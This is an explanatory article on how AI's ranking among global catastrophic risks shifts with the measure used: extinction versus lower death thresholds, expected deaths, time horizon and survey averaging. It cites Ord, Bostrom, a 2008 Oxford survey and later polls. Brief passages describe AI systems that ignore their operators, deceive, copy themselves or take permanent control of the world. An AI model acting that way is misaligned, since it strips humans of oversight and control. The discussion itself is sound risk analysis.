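# How AI's rank among global hazards changes when catastrophes short of extinction are counted

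## Measures of catastrophe and how the choice between them can reorder a list

A global catastrophic hazard is something that could kill people or wreck societies worldwide. Familiar examples are nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and asteroid impacts. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer one. People worry that humans will build machines more capable than themselves and lose control of them, or that someone will use such machines to do great harm. Since the 1990s, philosophers, scientists and forecasters have published probabilities for these hazards, partly to help decide where money and research time should go. The ranking depends on what is measured, and AI comes first on some measures but not on others.

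The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord published one of the fullest lists of hazards in *The Precipice* (2020). He estimated each hazard's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, within the next hundred years. He put unaligned AI (roughly, AI that pursues aims people did not want) at about 10%, engineered pandemics at 3.3%, nuclear war and climate change at 0.1% each, and natural pandemics at 0.01%. The rest of the list appears in an interview with Ord by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, and in a commentary, *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*.

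| Hazard | Ord's chance of existential catastrophe in the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-caused risks (nanotechnology, dystopias and so on) | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
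| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All hazards together | 1 in 6 |

These are Ord's considered guesses, and he presents them as such. In the caption to his table, he warns that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. The commentary calls even that margin surprisingly narrow for such a subject. Yet errors of that size could change the top of the list. If AI's figure were divided by three and that of engineered pandemics multiplied by three, the two would change places. The same adjustment would not reverse the order of AI and nuclear war, because their figures differ by a factor of a hundred. Four years later, in his talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged that the risk from climate change had gone down and the risk from nuclear war had gone up, with no clear direction for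 pandemics or AI, and that none of the figures had moved far.

### What Ord counts

Ord measures catastrophe by humanity's lost potential and counts deaths only indirectly. He told Wiblin and colleagues that on his definition the catastrophe happens when that potential is lost, whenever the deaths come. For an asteroid, that would be the last moment when people could still have launched a deflection mission or begun to stockpile enough food. His risk estimate also includes his expectation that people will recognize the dangers and respond. Without that response, he puts the total risk nearer 1 in 3.

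His 10% figure for AI is the product of two guesses, neither of which is about how many people die. He gives a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that, if they do, humanity fails to stay in charge of its own future.

A list of existential risks leaves out any disaster from which humanity recovers, however many people it kills. Ord puts the death toll of Covid-19 above 25 million but does not consider it an existential risk. A nuclear war that killed a billion people and left the survivors able to rebuild would not count either. His 0.1% estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war therefore does not imply that such a war is unlikely or would be mild. He says he kept the figure low because nobody knows of a scientific pathway from all-out war with present arsenals to extinction, or has a solid account of how war could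 permanently end civilisation. He had also hoped to show that climate change could be terrible and still pose hardly any existential risk, but found this harder than he expected.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

*Extinction* is the death of all humans. Forecasters sometimes use a fall in world population below 5,000 instead, so that somebody could in principle settle the question.

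*Existential catastrophe* is a broader notion than extinction. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* traces the term "existential risk" to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) counts a risk as existential if it threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or to permanently and drastically ruin its chances of developing in a desirable way. He distinguishes four ways this could happen. The first is early human extinction. People can go on living in the other three: humanity may never reach technological maturity, for instance because it never recovers from a collapse; it may reach maturity in a form that is flawed beyond repair; or it may reach maturity without such flaws but later ruin its prospects.

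*Permanent disempowerment* is a state in which humans survive but have permanently lost control of their future. It may involve few deaths or none. Ord compares it to the position of blackbirds and orangutans, which live on a planet whose future another species decides. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) describes a similar case, in which an oppressive human regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the whole world.

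A *global catastrophe* is a disaster above some stated threshold of harm, but the thresholds in use vary widely. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a web page for a 2008 conference and book at Oxford, counts 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage as enough and 10,000 deaths or $10 billion as too little, and deliberately leaves the line between them open. Baum's *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks* takes the upper pair as the book's definition. Climate researchers have set much higher thresholds. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses "global decimation risk" for the loss of at least 10% of the world's population and "global catastrophic risk" for the loss of 25%, in both cases with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. It calls these cut-offs partly arbitrary.

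With 8 billion people alive, ten million deaths is about one person in 800, while a tenth of humanity is 800 million and a quarter is 2 billion. Covid-19 exceeds the lowest of these thresholds but falls far short of the others. The influenza pandemic that began in 1918 also exceeds only the lowest, having killed 3 to 6% of the world's population by the figures that Wiblin and colleagues give. Raising the threshold for a "global catastrophe" from ten million deaths to a tenth of humanity therefore removes every event of the past century from the list.

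A *sub-extinction catastrophe* is a global catastrophe that leaves enough survivors for humanity to continue.

### The exceedance curve

The order of a list of hazards can depend on the threshold chosen, so it is better to compare them at every threshold at once. An exceedance curve makes this possible. For a given hazard and period, the *exceedance probability* at n is the chance that the hazard kills at least n people. The curve plots this probability on the vertical axis against n on the horizontal axis, from zero to the whole population. It never rises as n grows, because any event that kills at least a billion people also kills at least a million.

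Asteroids show why the curve usually falls. Ord gives astronomers' estimate that an asteroid more than 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 1.5 million centuries. Smaller ones hit far more often and do less damage. Comets of all sizes taken together are about a hundred times less likely than asteroids to hit the Earth. But a greater share of comets are large, so at 10 kilometres across the raw chances of impact are about the same. Comets also tend to arrive faster and are harder to detect and deflect. Ranking the two by the chance of any impact would therefore put asteroids far ahead, while considering only the biggest impacts would produce a tie or make comets the greater concern.

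Two hazards can also swap ranks as the death threshold rises, because one is more likely to kill a great many people and the other is more likely to kill everybody. Hadshar reports that superforecasters (generalist forecasters with good records on short-run questions) in a 2022 tournament thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill at least a tenth of humanity, but AI was more likely to cause extinction.

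Each of the common measures corresponds to something on this graph. The chance of a global catastrophe is the height of the curve at the chosen threshold. The chance of extinction is its height at the far right, where n is everyone. *Expected deaths*, the sum over all possible outcomes of the number killed times the probability of that outcome, is the area under the whole curve. For a population N and a death toll D,

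E[D] = ∫₀ᴺ P(D ≥ n) dn.

This extends the usual definition of risk in risk analysis, which Baum gives as probability multiplied by magnitude, to a hazard that could do many different amounts of damage.

The graph also shows that one part of a curve can reveal little about another. Ord's main evidence on natural hazards is that humanity has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If the chance of extinction had been 1% in each, the odds of surviving this long would have been about two in a billion, so the natural risk per century must be much lower than 1%. This argument applies only to the right-hand end of the curve. Humanity could have lasted this long despite frequent plagues that killed a large share of people, and such plagues did occur. Natural pandemics can therefore rank near the bottom of Ord's list even though they have killed so many people. The Black Death, for example, killed between a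 quarter and a half of all Europeans.

### An invented example

Suppose 8 billion people face two hazards over the same period. Hazard A has a 1% chance of causing extinction and causes no other harm. Hazard B has a 10% chance of killing a tenth of humanity and, separately, a 0.05% chance of causing extinction.

| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction | 1% | 0.05% |
| Chance that at least a tenth of humanity dies | 1% | 10.05% |
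| Chance of extinction, given that at least a tenth dies | 100% | about 0.5% |
| Expected deaths | 80 million | 84 million |

The same forecasts rank A and B differently depending on the measure. A is twenty times as likely as B to cause extinction, but B is ten times as likely as A to kill at least a tenth of humanity. Their expected deaths are nearly equal, at 80 million for A (1% of 8 billion) and 84 million for B (10% of 800 million plus 0.05% of 8 billion).

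The third row explains the reversal. It holds the *conditional extinction probability*, the chance that a catastrophe, once it has passed the stated threshold, ends in extinction. For any threshold T,

P(extinction) = P(at least T deaths) × P(extinction | at least T deaths).

B is ten times as likely as A to reach the threshold, but A is two hundred times as likely as B to cause extinction once it has reached it. In general, a hazard that is less likely than another to reach a threshold is still more likely to cause extinction if it leads on conditional extinction probability by a larger ratio than it trails at the threshold.

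Much of the argument about AI's rank is about this one factor. Ord's remarks on nuclear war imply a low value for it, and his treatment of disease shows what might raise it. A natural pathogen evolves to spread, and it kills its hosts only insofar as killing helps it spread. But someone who engineers a pathogen as a weapon may be trying to kill as many people as possible, and an omnicidal group may be trying to kill everyone. Ord gives this intent as the main reason for rating engineered pandemics hundreds of times riskier than natural ones. The classic story about AI is a more extreme case, because a system that is more capable than its opponents and is trying to remove them has no obvious reason to stop at a tenth of them. Anyone who finds that story plausible will see AI as something like hazard A, while someone who expects AI to do its damage through accidents, or as a tool in ordinary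 wars, will draw a curve more like B's.

Nobody can measure a conditional extinction probability, because humanity has never gone extinct. But the lack of a known mechanism doesn't justify setting it to zero. Bostrom points out that when an analysis yields a tiny probability, the chance that the analysis is seriously flawed may be much larger. Suppose a study finds a one-in-a-million chance that some war would end in extinction. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the study is badly wrong, and a one-in-ten chance of extinction if it is, the possibility of error alone adds a one-in-10,000 chance of extinction, a hundred times the study's own estimate.

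### When extinction dominates expected deaths

An extinction risk can still rank above hazards that kill more often when the measure switches from extinction to expected deaths. With 8 billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk adds 80 million expected deaths. A hazard that kills a tenth of humanity at a time would need a probability of 10% to add as many.

If hazard A's chance of causing extinction were 2% instead of 1%, its expected deaths would be 160 million, almost double B's, although B would still be five times as likely to reach the one-tenth threshold. If that chance were 0.1%, A's expected deaths would be 8 million, about a tenth of B's. Switching the measure from extinction risk to expected deaths therefore lowers A's rank in the second case but not the first, and the two cases differ only in the estimate of A's extinction risk.

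If every AI catastrophe on Ord's list killed everyone, which he does not assume, his numbers would imply 800 million expected deaths from AI. A nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity would have to be certain to happen this century to match that. Anyone who accepts a 10% chance of extinction from AI will rank AI above nuclear war on nearly any count of expected deaths, but a sceptic who puts that chance at 0.01% will not. Counting deaths short of extinction therefore need not lower AI's rank, and anyone who claims that it does has to give the probability of extinction they are assuming.

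When catastrophes are measured by expected deaths, an extinction counts as only 8 billion deaths. Longtermists think this is far too low, because they hold that effects on the far future, including people not yet born, matter greatly to what we should do now. Bostrom's "maxipok" rule is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, regardless of the death count.

### The period covered

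Hazards can rank differently over the next ten years than over the next hundred, even if everyone agrees on the risk from each hazard. For example, one hazard might have a 0.1% chance of causing disaster each year, while another poses no danger for twenty years and then has a 0.2% chance each year. The first ranks higher over a decade, with about a 1% chance of disaster compared with zero, but the second ranks higher over a century, with about 15% compared with 9.5%.

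Nuclear weapons seem to pose a steady risk, since the arsenals already exist. In 2020 Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he did not really think AI or engineered pandemics could cause such a catastrophe in the next year, but that they well might within a hundred years. A ten-year list based on those beliefs would have had to put AI low. A short horizon lowers AI's rank less as the technology matures, so old short-run rankings go out of date faster than old long-run ones.

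The length of the period also affects how alarming a number sounds. In a database of published estimates, Aird (2020) converts one estimate of 0.2% a year into 18% a century, which describes the same danger. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that focusing on cumulative risk rather than the risk in each period is one of the errors that inflate the apparent value of reducing existential risk. Lowering this decade's risk does not by itself lower the risk in every later decade. A ranking by century totals is therefore a poor guide to what action in the next few years can achieve, unless the risk arises in those years.

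### Which hazard gets the blame

If terrorists used an AI system to design a pathogen, then released it and killed a billion people, the deaths could count under AI, engineered pandemics, or both. Choosing between these requires a rule for attributing deaths, because the facts of the event don't settle the question. Few lists include an explicit one.

Ord discusses this very case, in which language models make it easier for malicious people to engineer a pandemic, and he files it under pandemics. His row for AI is harder to interpret. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* sets out five things that it might cover:

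- systems that do not even try to follow their operators' wishes
- systems that try and make catastrophic mistakes
- systems that faithfully serve a malicious or power-hungry operator
- systems that serve the values people think they have, where those are the wrong ones
- systems that cause harm as a by-product, for example by destabilising nuclear strategy

Ord concentrates on the first of these and mentions some of the others. According to the commentary, it is unclear which of them his 1 in 10 estimate includes. If the estimate covers only rogue systems, his total for everything AI might cause would be higher.

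The rule for attributing disasters to hazards can change AI's place on the list. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, and AI is indispensable to the pathogen's design in half of the cases. A list that attributes each disaster to its physical cause gives pandemics 2% and AI 0%. A list that counts each disaster under every hazard without which it would not have happened gives pandemics 2% and AI 1%, so the rows add up to more than the total risk. A list that attributes each disaster to its trigger, and treats AI as the trigger whenever it designed the pathogen, gives pandemics 1% and AI 1%.

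Other hazards raise the same difficulty. Kemp and colleagues argue that climate change could trigger other catastrophes, such as international conflict or the spread of infectious disease, and could leave humanity less able to recover from a nuclear war. Ord has tried to estimate such indirect effects by asking how much total existential risk would fall if a given problem went away. His rough guess for climate change, which Aird records, is between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, compared with 0.1% for the direct effect. For war between great powers, his estimate is more than one percentage point, at least ten times his direct figure for nuclear war, though not every such war would involve nuclear weapons. Most of that extra risk must already be counted under other hazards in his table, perhaps including AI, since countries at war may rush to build and deploy dangerous technology. AI still ranks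 first on his list by either measure, though it might not on a list with smaller gaps between the hazards.

### Whether survivors' loss of control counts

AI is unusual among the hazards because one of the outcomes people fear most from it might kill nobody. If an AI system took permanent charge of the world but left everyone alive, it would very likely have caused an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, yet it would add nothing to a count of deaths. An asteroid that killed nobody would not be a catastrophe by either measure.

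Converting Ord's 10% into expected deaths therefore requires knowing the share of the outcomes it covers in which people die, which he does not give. If everyone dies in all of them, the figure is 800 million. If the whole population survives in half of them, it is 400 million, and if humans always survive as a powerless species, it is zero. So part of AI's lead on lists of existential risk may come from outcomes that a ranking by deaths leaves out. Whether to count them is a value judgment that better forecasting will not settle.

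Measures that depend on permanence are also hard to apply, because nobody can ever check that a loss of control is permanent, whereas a forecaster can check a death toll at least roughly. Greaves observes that if an existential catastrophe is an event that in fact destroys most of the future's value, people living just after a global takeover could not be sure that the takeover qualified, since the regime might look permanent and fall a generation later. For this reason, she explores definitions based on expected value, which make a takeover catastrophic if it drastically worsens the prospects at the time.

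Some cases of human extinction may not count as existential catastrophes. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, which might include an AI that replaced us. Greaves allows that an AI takeover in which humans die out might not be an existential catastrophe if the AI went on to create large numbers of beings with good lives. A count of deaths would be the same either way. Some ethical views do not regard early extinction as enormously bad, but Greaves expects that people who hold them would still count a permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe. For them, such a tyranny could be worse than extinction even if it killed no one.

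### Medians and means

When a group of forecasters estimates the probability of a catastrophe, the mean is usually the right way to combine their estimates for calculating expected deaths. If each forecaster deserves equal weight, the group's expected deaths from extinction are the mean probability times the population. Using the median, which is the middle forecaster's answer, can give a different figure, but most surveys and tournaments publish medians.

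The median and mean of a set of forecasts can differ widely. In July 2019, according to Aird, users of the forecasting platform Metaculus gave a median probability of 1% that no humans would be alive in 2100, and a mean of 8%. For a population of 8 billion, those probabilities correspond to 80 million and 640 million expected deaths.

Gaps of this size arise because most forecasters give rare disasters a very low probability and a few give a much higher one. If ninety out of a hundred forecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.1% and ten put it at 30%, the median is 0.1%, the same as if all hundred had said 0.1%. The mean is just over 3%, about thirty times higher, almost entirely because of the ten high estimates.

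There is still a decent argument for the median, because a single respondent who answers carelessly or wants to make a point can distort the mean. One person in a hundred who types 50% adds half a percentage point to the group's mean, five times Ord's entire figure for nuclear war. Publishing the median protects against this, but calculating expected deaths requires the mean.

Taking the mean of forecasts can change the order of a list as well as the totals, because forecasters disagree about some hazards more than others. The point estimates that Aird collected for AI run from 0.05% to 50%, while those for extinction or existential catastrophe from nuclear war run from about 0.005% to 1%. The estimates are not independent and do not all measure quite the same thing, but a few people think the danger from AI is very high, and hardly anybody says that about extinction from nuclear war. Those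 few high estimates raise the mean for AI, which tends to move it up the list.

A forecast for a single threshold gives only a minimum for expected deaths. A 5% chance that at least a tenth of humanity dies implies at least 40 million expected deaths, because each such catastrophe would kill 800 million or more. The amount above that minimum depends on the average toll above the threshold, which depends heavily on the chance that the catastrophe kills everyone.

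## Surveys of experts and of the public

*Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, points out that the probabilities of global catastrophes cannot be worked out from past events, because such catastrophes are rare and the worst kinds have never happened. Researchers often ask people for their judgement instead. To show whether AI's rank depends on the number of deaths considered, a survey must ask the same people about several hazards at more than one death-toll threshold. Most surveys cover a single hazard or a single threshold, but an informal poll from 2008 covers eight hazards at three thresholds.

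### The Oxford conference survey of 2008

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, published the guesses of people attending a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford that July. For each hazard, participants gave the chance that it would kill at least one million people, at least one billion people, or everyone, before 2100. These are the medians, in order of the extinction figure:

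| Hazard | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest single engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest single nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest single natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
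| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

At one million dead, AI ranks seventh of the eight hazards, ahead only of nanotechnology accidents. At one billion, it ties with natural pandemics for fifth. At extinction, it ties for first with nanotechnology weapons (those made with machines that build things molecule by molecule). Natural pandemics fall from second at one million dead to seventh at extinction.

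AI rises in rank as the death threshold increases because its estimated probability falls only from 10% for a million deaths to 5% for a billion, and stays at 5% for extinction. Taken literally, these figures imply that any AI disaster that killed a billion people would kill everyone. The probability of extinction given a billion deaths is therefore 100% for AI, compared with 10% for nuclear war and 1% for natural pandemics. AI's figures follow the same pattern as those for the invented hazard A, which killed everyone or no one.

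The wording of the question probably encouraged this answer. Participants gave a figure for people killed by "superintelligent AI", which suggests a machine that can outwit any human resistance. The phrase leaves out deaths caused by weaker systems that malfunction or by people using AI as a weapon, which are the AI disasters most likely to stop short of extinction. Participants who expected many deaths of that kind had no obvious row for them.

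Every question in the survey was about deaths, so AI's tie for first place does not reflect outcomes in which humans survive but lose control of their future. Several participants suggested totalitarian world government as an additional hazard, but none of the survey's columns could have measured it.

### Expected deaths from the Oxford figures

Three thresholds are enough for a rough estimate of expected deaths. The difference between neighbouring columns gives the chance that a hazard's death toll lands between the two thresholds. For nuclear war, there is a 20% chance of between one million and one billion deaths, a 9% chance of more than a billion with survivors, and a 1% chance of extinction. If each outcome kills the smallest number its bracket allows, then with 8 billion people alive the totals are:

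- Nuclear war: (20% × 1 million) + (9% × 1 billion) + (1% × 8 billion) ≈ 170 million
- AI: (5% × 1 million) + (0% × 1 billion) + (5% × 8 billion) ≈ 400 million

Setting each bracket to its upper limit in the same sum gives a ceiling. The calculation treats the medians as means and leaves out disasters that kill fewer than a million people, which add at most a million expected deaths to any row.

| Hazard | Chance of extinction once a billion have died | Minimum expected deaths | Maximum expected deaths |
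|---|---|---|---|
| All wars | 13% | 580 million | 3.1 billion |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 50% | 450 million | 950 million |
| Superintelligent AI | 100% | 400 million | 450 million |
| Engineered pandemic | 20% | 240 million | 1 billion |
| Nuclear wars | 10% | 170 million | 1 billion |
| Natural pandemic | 1% | 54 million | 950 million |
| Nanotechnology accident | 50% | 45 million | 120 million |
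| Nuclear terrorism | 3% | 12 million | 220 million |

When each catastrophe is counted at its minimum death toll, AI ranks well ahead of nuclear war and both kinds of pandemic, even though all three are at least three times as likely to kill a million people. For nuclear war to overtake AI, the wars that kill more than a billion people but leave survivors would have to kill about 3.6 billion on average, or 45% of humanity. (At that average, 9% of the toll plus the 80 million from extinction is about 400 million, the figure for AI.) The required average would be somewhat lower if smaller wars also killed more than their minimum. For engineered pandemics to overtake AI, the average would have to be about 3 billion.

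Either average is possible, so the Oxford figures do not establish whether AI or nuclear war ranks higher. AI's expected deaths fall in a narrow range because nearly all of them come from extinction, where the toll is known. Expected deaths from nuclear war could be anywhere between 170 million and a billion, depending on how many people a very bad war would kill, and the survey had no questions about tolls between one billion and extinction.

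All wars together do rank above AI at every point in the ranges, with a minimum of 580 million expected deaths against AI's maximum of 450 million. But that row covers every war, civil or international, for more than ninety years. It includes the nuclear wars counted in their own row, and presumably wars fought with engineered germs or nanotechnology, so it overlaps with several other rows.

AI's rank depends almost entirely on the extinction estimate. If the median had been 2% instead of 5% at both of the higher thresholds, AI's minimum would have been 160 million, slightly below nuclear war's. If only deaths in catastrophes short of extinction are counted, AI's minimum falls to 50,000, the lowest of the eight, while nuclear war's is still 90 million. On the same set of answers, AI therefore ranks joint first when only extinction is counted, third when smaller catastrophes are added, and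 last when only smaller catastrophes are counted.

### How far to trust the Oxford figures

Sandberg and Bostrom advise taking the results "with a grain of salt". They do not report how many people answered. The respondents had chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophes, so they may have been more worried than most scholars. The medians also leave out blank answers, which some participants may have given because they thought the chance was zero. If that happened most often with the more speculative hazards, leaving out the blanks inflated the figures for AI and nanotechnology most.

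The list of hazards may also have affected the answers. War and nanotechnology each appear in more than one row, and people tend to give a higher total when a danger is divided into parts, an effect that Sandberg and Bostrom call unpacking bias. War can also pass the thresholds more easily because its deaths are added up to 2100, while a pandemic has to reach the threshold in a single outbreak. The survey had no question about climate change. Several participants wrote in climate disasters as a significant risk, but the results do not show where climate would have ranked at a million or a billion deaths.

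Equal medians can also hide different means. Suppose three people put the chance that AI kills a billion people at 2%, 5% and 20%, and the chance that it causes extinction at 1%, 5% and 6%. The median is 5% for both questions, as in the Oxford survey, but the mean is 9% for a billion deaths and 4% for extinction. In this example, more than half of the mean probability of a billion deaths comes from disasters that leave survivors. The identical Oxford medians are therefore weaker evidence than they look that an AI disaster killing a billion people would kill everyone. Some participants may also have answered 5% because it is a round number.

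Such rankings can become outdated, as nanotechnology shows. Participants in 2008 rated nanotechnology weapons as likely as AI to cause extinction, and more likely to cause a catastrophe at both lower thresholds. Twelve years later, Ord gave nanotechnology and several other human-caused risks together a fifth of his figure for AI. The 2008 survey shows how one group's ranking changed with the threshold, but it is a poor guide to the size of any of these risks today.

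### Specialists on a single hazard

Later surveys have been larger and more careful, but the two most relevant to AI and nuclear war each cover one hazard.

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear specialists and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year span by 2045. The specialists had at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. Their median estimate was 5%, and the superforecasters' was 1%. A sample of the American public gave 10%, though the researchers had originally recruited this sample through Facebook advertisements aimed at people interested in subjects such as world news. The median specialist or superforecaster spent nine hours on the study's two questionnaires, probably far longer than anyone would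 spend on a survey form at a conference.

Their estimates depended a good deal on current politics. The median participant thought that violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. The median specialist gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk. One war could therefore change a ranking for the next twenty years, even if everyone's view of how deadly nuclear weapons are stayed the same.

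At a constant yearly rate, the specialists' 5% is about 0.25% a year, and the Oxford participants' 30% for a million deaths by 2100 is about 0.4% a year. These rates are fairly close, given that the specialists' threshold was ten times higher. The specialists' figure is still five times the superforecasters', and few events have occurred that could show which group is more accurate. In the Lugar survey of 2005, which Williams and colleagues summarise, 79 security specialists gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, but a 20% forecast already implied an 80% chance of that outcome.

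In their 2024 study, Williams and colleagues asked only about the 10-million-death threshold, which gives one point on nuclear war's exceedance curve. A 5% chance of at least 10 million deaths implies a minimum of 500,000 expected deaths. The Oxford figures implied at least 170 million, nearly all from wars with more than a billion dead. Because the 2024 study did not ask about those larger wars, nobody can calculate from its results whether nuclear war outranks AI on expected deaths or on extinction.

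*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 AI experts took part in up to three rounds. The researchers divided the dangers of AI into 24 domains, and each expert rated only the domains they knew about. For each of these, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the following five years.

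If governments and companies carried on as they were, the experts gave 18 of the 24 domains at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The highest figures were:

- 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, such as deception and the ability of a system to copy itself
- 21.0% for the use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks
- 18.0% for the concentration of power

With practical, affordable precautions in place, the experts still gave every domain at least 5%.

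### Why the nuclear and AI surveys do not give a ranking

The estimates of 21.5% for AI and 5% for nuclear war rest on different thresholds, averages and periods, so they do not show that AI is four times as likely to cause a catastrophe. The threshold in the AI study was one million deaths, a tenth of the nuclear threshold. The AI percentages are means, while the nuclear ones are medians, which are usually lower than means for rare disasters. Both differences raise the AI figure relative to the nuclear one. The difference in period has the opposite effect, because the AI estimates cover only five years and the nuclear estimates cover about twenty-one.

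The biggest difference is that an AI catastrophe in the Delphi study need not kill anyone. Financial losses above $100 billion qualified, as did intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. The experts gave each risk one figure covering all these outcomes, so nobody can extract the chance of a million deaths from it. Concentration of power could score 18% even if it caused no deaths. False information, which got 12.8%, might reach the threshold through bad financial decisions alone.

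The money threshold is also low compared with the death threshold. The Future of Humanity Institute's thresholds for a global catastrophe equate to $1 million per death, and at that rate a million deaths would correspond to $1 trillion. Saeri and colleagues set the money threshold at $100 billion, a tenth of that. They first set it at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some AI risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year.

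Counting financial losses as well as deaths raises AI relative to nuclear war because there are many more ways for AI to cause large losses without many deaths. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI-assisted fraud costs $100 billion and, separately, a 0.5% chance that AI kills a million people. AI then has about a 10.5% chance of causing a catastrophe under the Delphi definition, but 0.5% if only deaths count. A nuclear war that destroyed $100 billion of property would probably kill many people too, so its two probabilities would be much closer. A financial threshold would also raise climate change, perhaps more than AI, but the study covered only AI. In a related comparison, Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of about 800 million deaths produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030.

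The 24 percentages cannot be added to give a total for AI, either, because the domains overlap. An AI system that helped someone build a biological weapon, for example, would fit under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The experts did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe across all the domains.

Even with matching questions, a ranking assembled from separate surveys of specialists would have a bias that the Oxford poll avoided. People who think a hazard is serious are more likely to work on it and to answer a survey about it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their volunteers may be more worried than AI experts in general, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. If AI's figure came from AI specialists and nuclear war's from nuclear specialists, the ranking would partly reflect how alarmed each profession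 is. In the Oxford poll, the same people judged every hazard, so a pessimistic respondent could raise the estimates for all of them together.

AI specialists do not always rank AI as the greatest hazard. *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process* (Broad and Metz, New York Times, September 2026) quotes Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He compared an AI system that escapes and kills millions with a virus that does the same, and said the virus was the greater worry, calling it "no contest". This agrees with the Oxford column for one million deaths, where both kinds of pandemic are well ahead of AI. He was not comparing the chances that AI or a virus would cause extinction.

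### What the public expects to cause extinction

Even when asked about extinction, the British public names AI less often than several other hazards. For *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), the research group Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name, in their own words, the three things most likely to end humanity in the next hundred years. After weighting the answers to match the adult population, it estimated that 58% of adults would name climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics, 25% asteroids and other cosmic events, 10% natural disasters, and 9% AI.

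The polling company YouGov has often asked a similar question, letting people choose up to three answers from a list. Its first British results are in *Nearly four in ten people think that nuclear weapons are the most* (2016). *Artificial Intelligence* and *The Rapture*, both published in 2025, contain American results from that year.

| Poll | Nuclear war | Climate change | Pandemic | Asteroid | AI |
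|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2016, from a list | 38% | 31% | 27% | 26% | 5% |
| Britain, 2023, from a list | 55% | 38% | 29% | 20% | 17% |
| Britain, 2024, own words | 42% | 58% | 37% | 25% | 9% |
| United States, August 2025, from a list | 55% | 34% | 26% | 22% | 16% |
| United States, September 2025, from a list | 51% | 35% | 26% | 25% | 12% |

(In the 2024 row, "nuclear war" includes other weapons of mass destruction and "asteroid" includes other cosmic events.)

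AI came fifth in the American poll of August 2025 and seventh in September, when it fell behind volcanoes and tsunamis, and a religious apocalypse. The September questionnaire was largely about the Rapture and the end of the world, which may have made respondents more likely to think of religion. AI's four-point drop is about as large as chance differences between two samples of this size could produce.

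Seeing AI on a list seems to make people more willing to choose it. In Britain, 17% picked it from YouGov's list, about twice the share who named it a year later when Rethink Priorities asked an open question. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may find the idea plausible only once someone mentions it, or may worry about looking silly if they raise it themselves. For climate change, the open question gave the higher figure. But YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two causes each, while nearly all of Rethink Priorities' respondents named three, so the gap for AI is probably larger than these figures show.

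These percentages measure how many people name a hazard, not how likely they think it is. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey of Americans, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 15%, three times the Oxford median, though the most common answer was around 1%. Americans can therefore give AI a higher probability of causing extinction than specialists do and still rank it below several other hazards, if they give those hazards higher probabilities too.

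Climate change accounts for much of the disagreement between the public and groups that put AI first. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group that takes this position, discusses the disagreement in *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*. It ranks AI and catastrophic pandemics as its top two problems. It accepts that climate change is doing tremendous harm but does not think it is very likely to cause extinction. People answering a poll may not distinguish between great harm and extinction, and may simply name the biggest dangers they can think of. The 80,000 Hours list also favours neglected problems, so it would differ from a ranking by probability even if everyone agreed on the facts.

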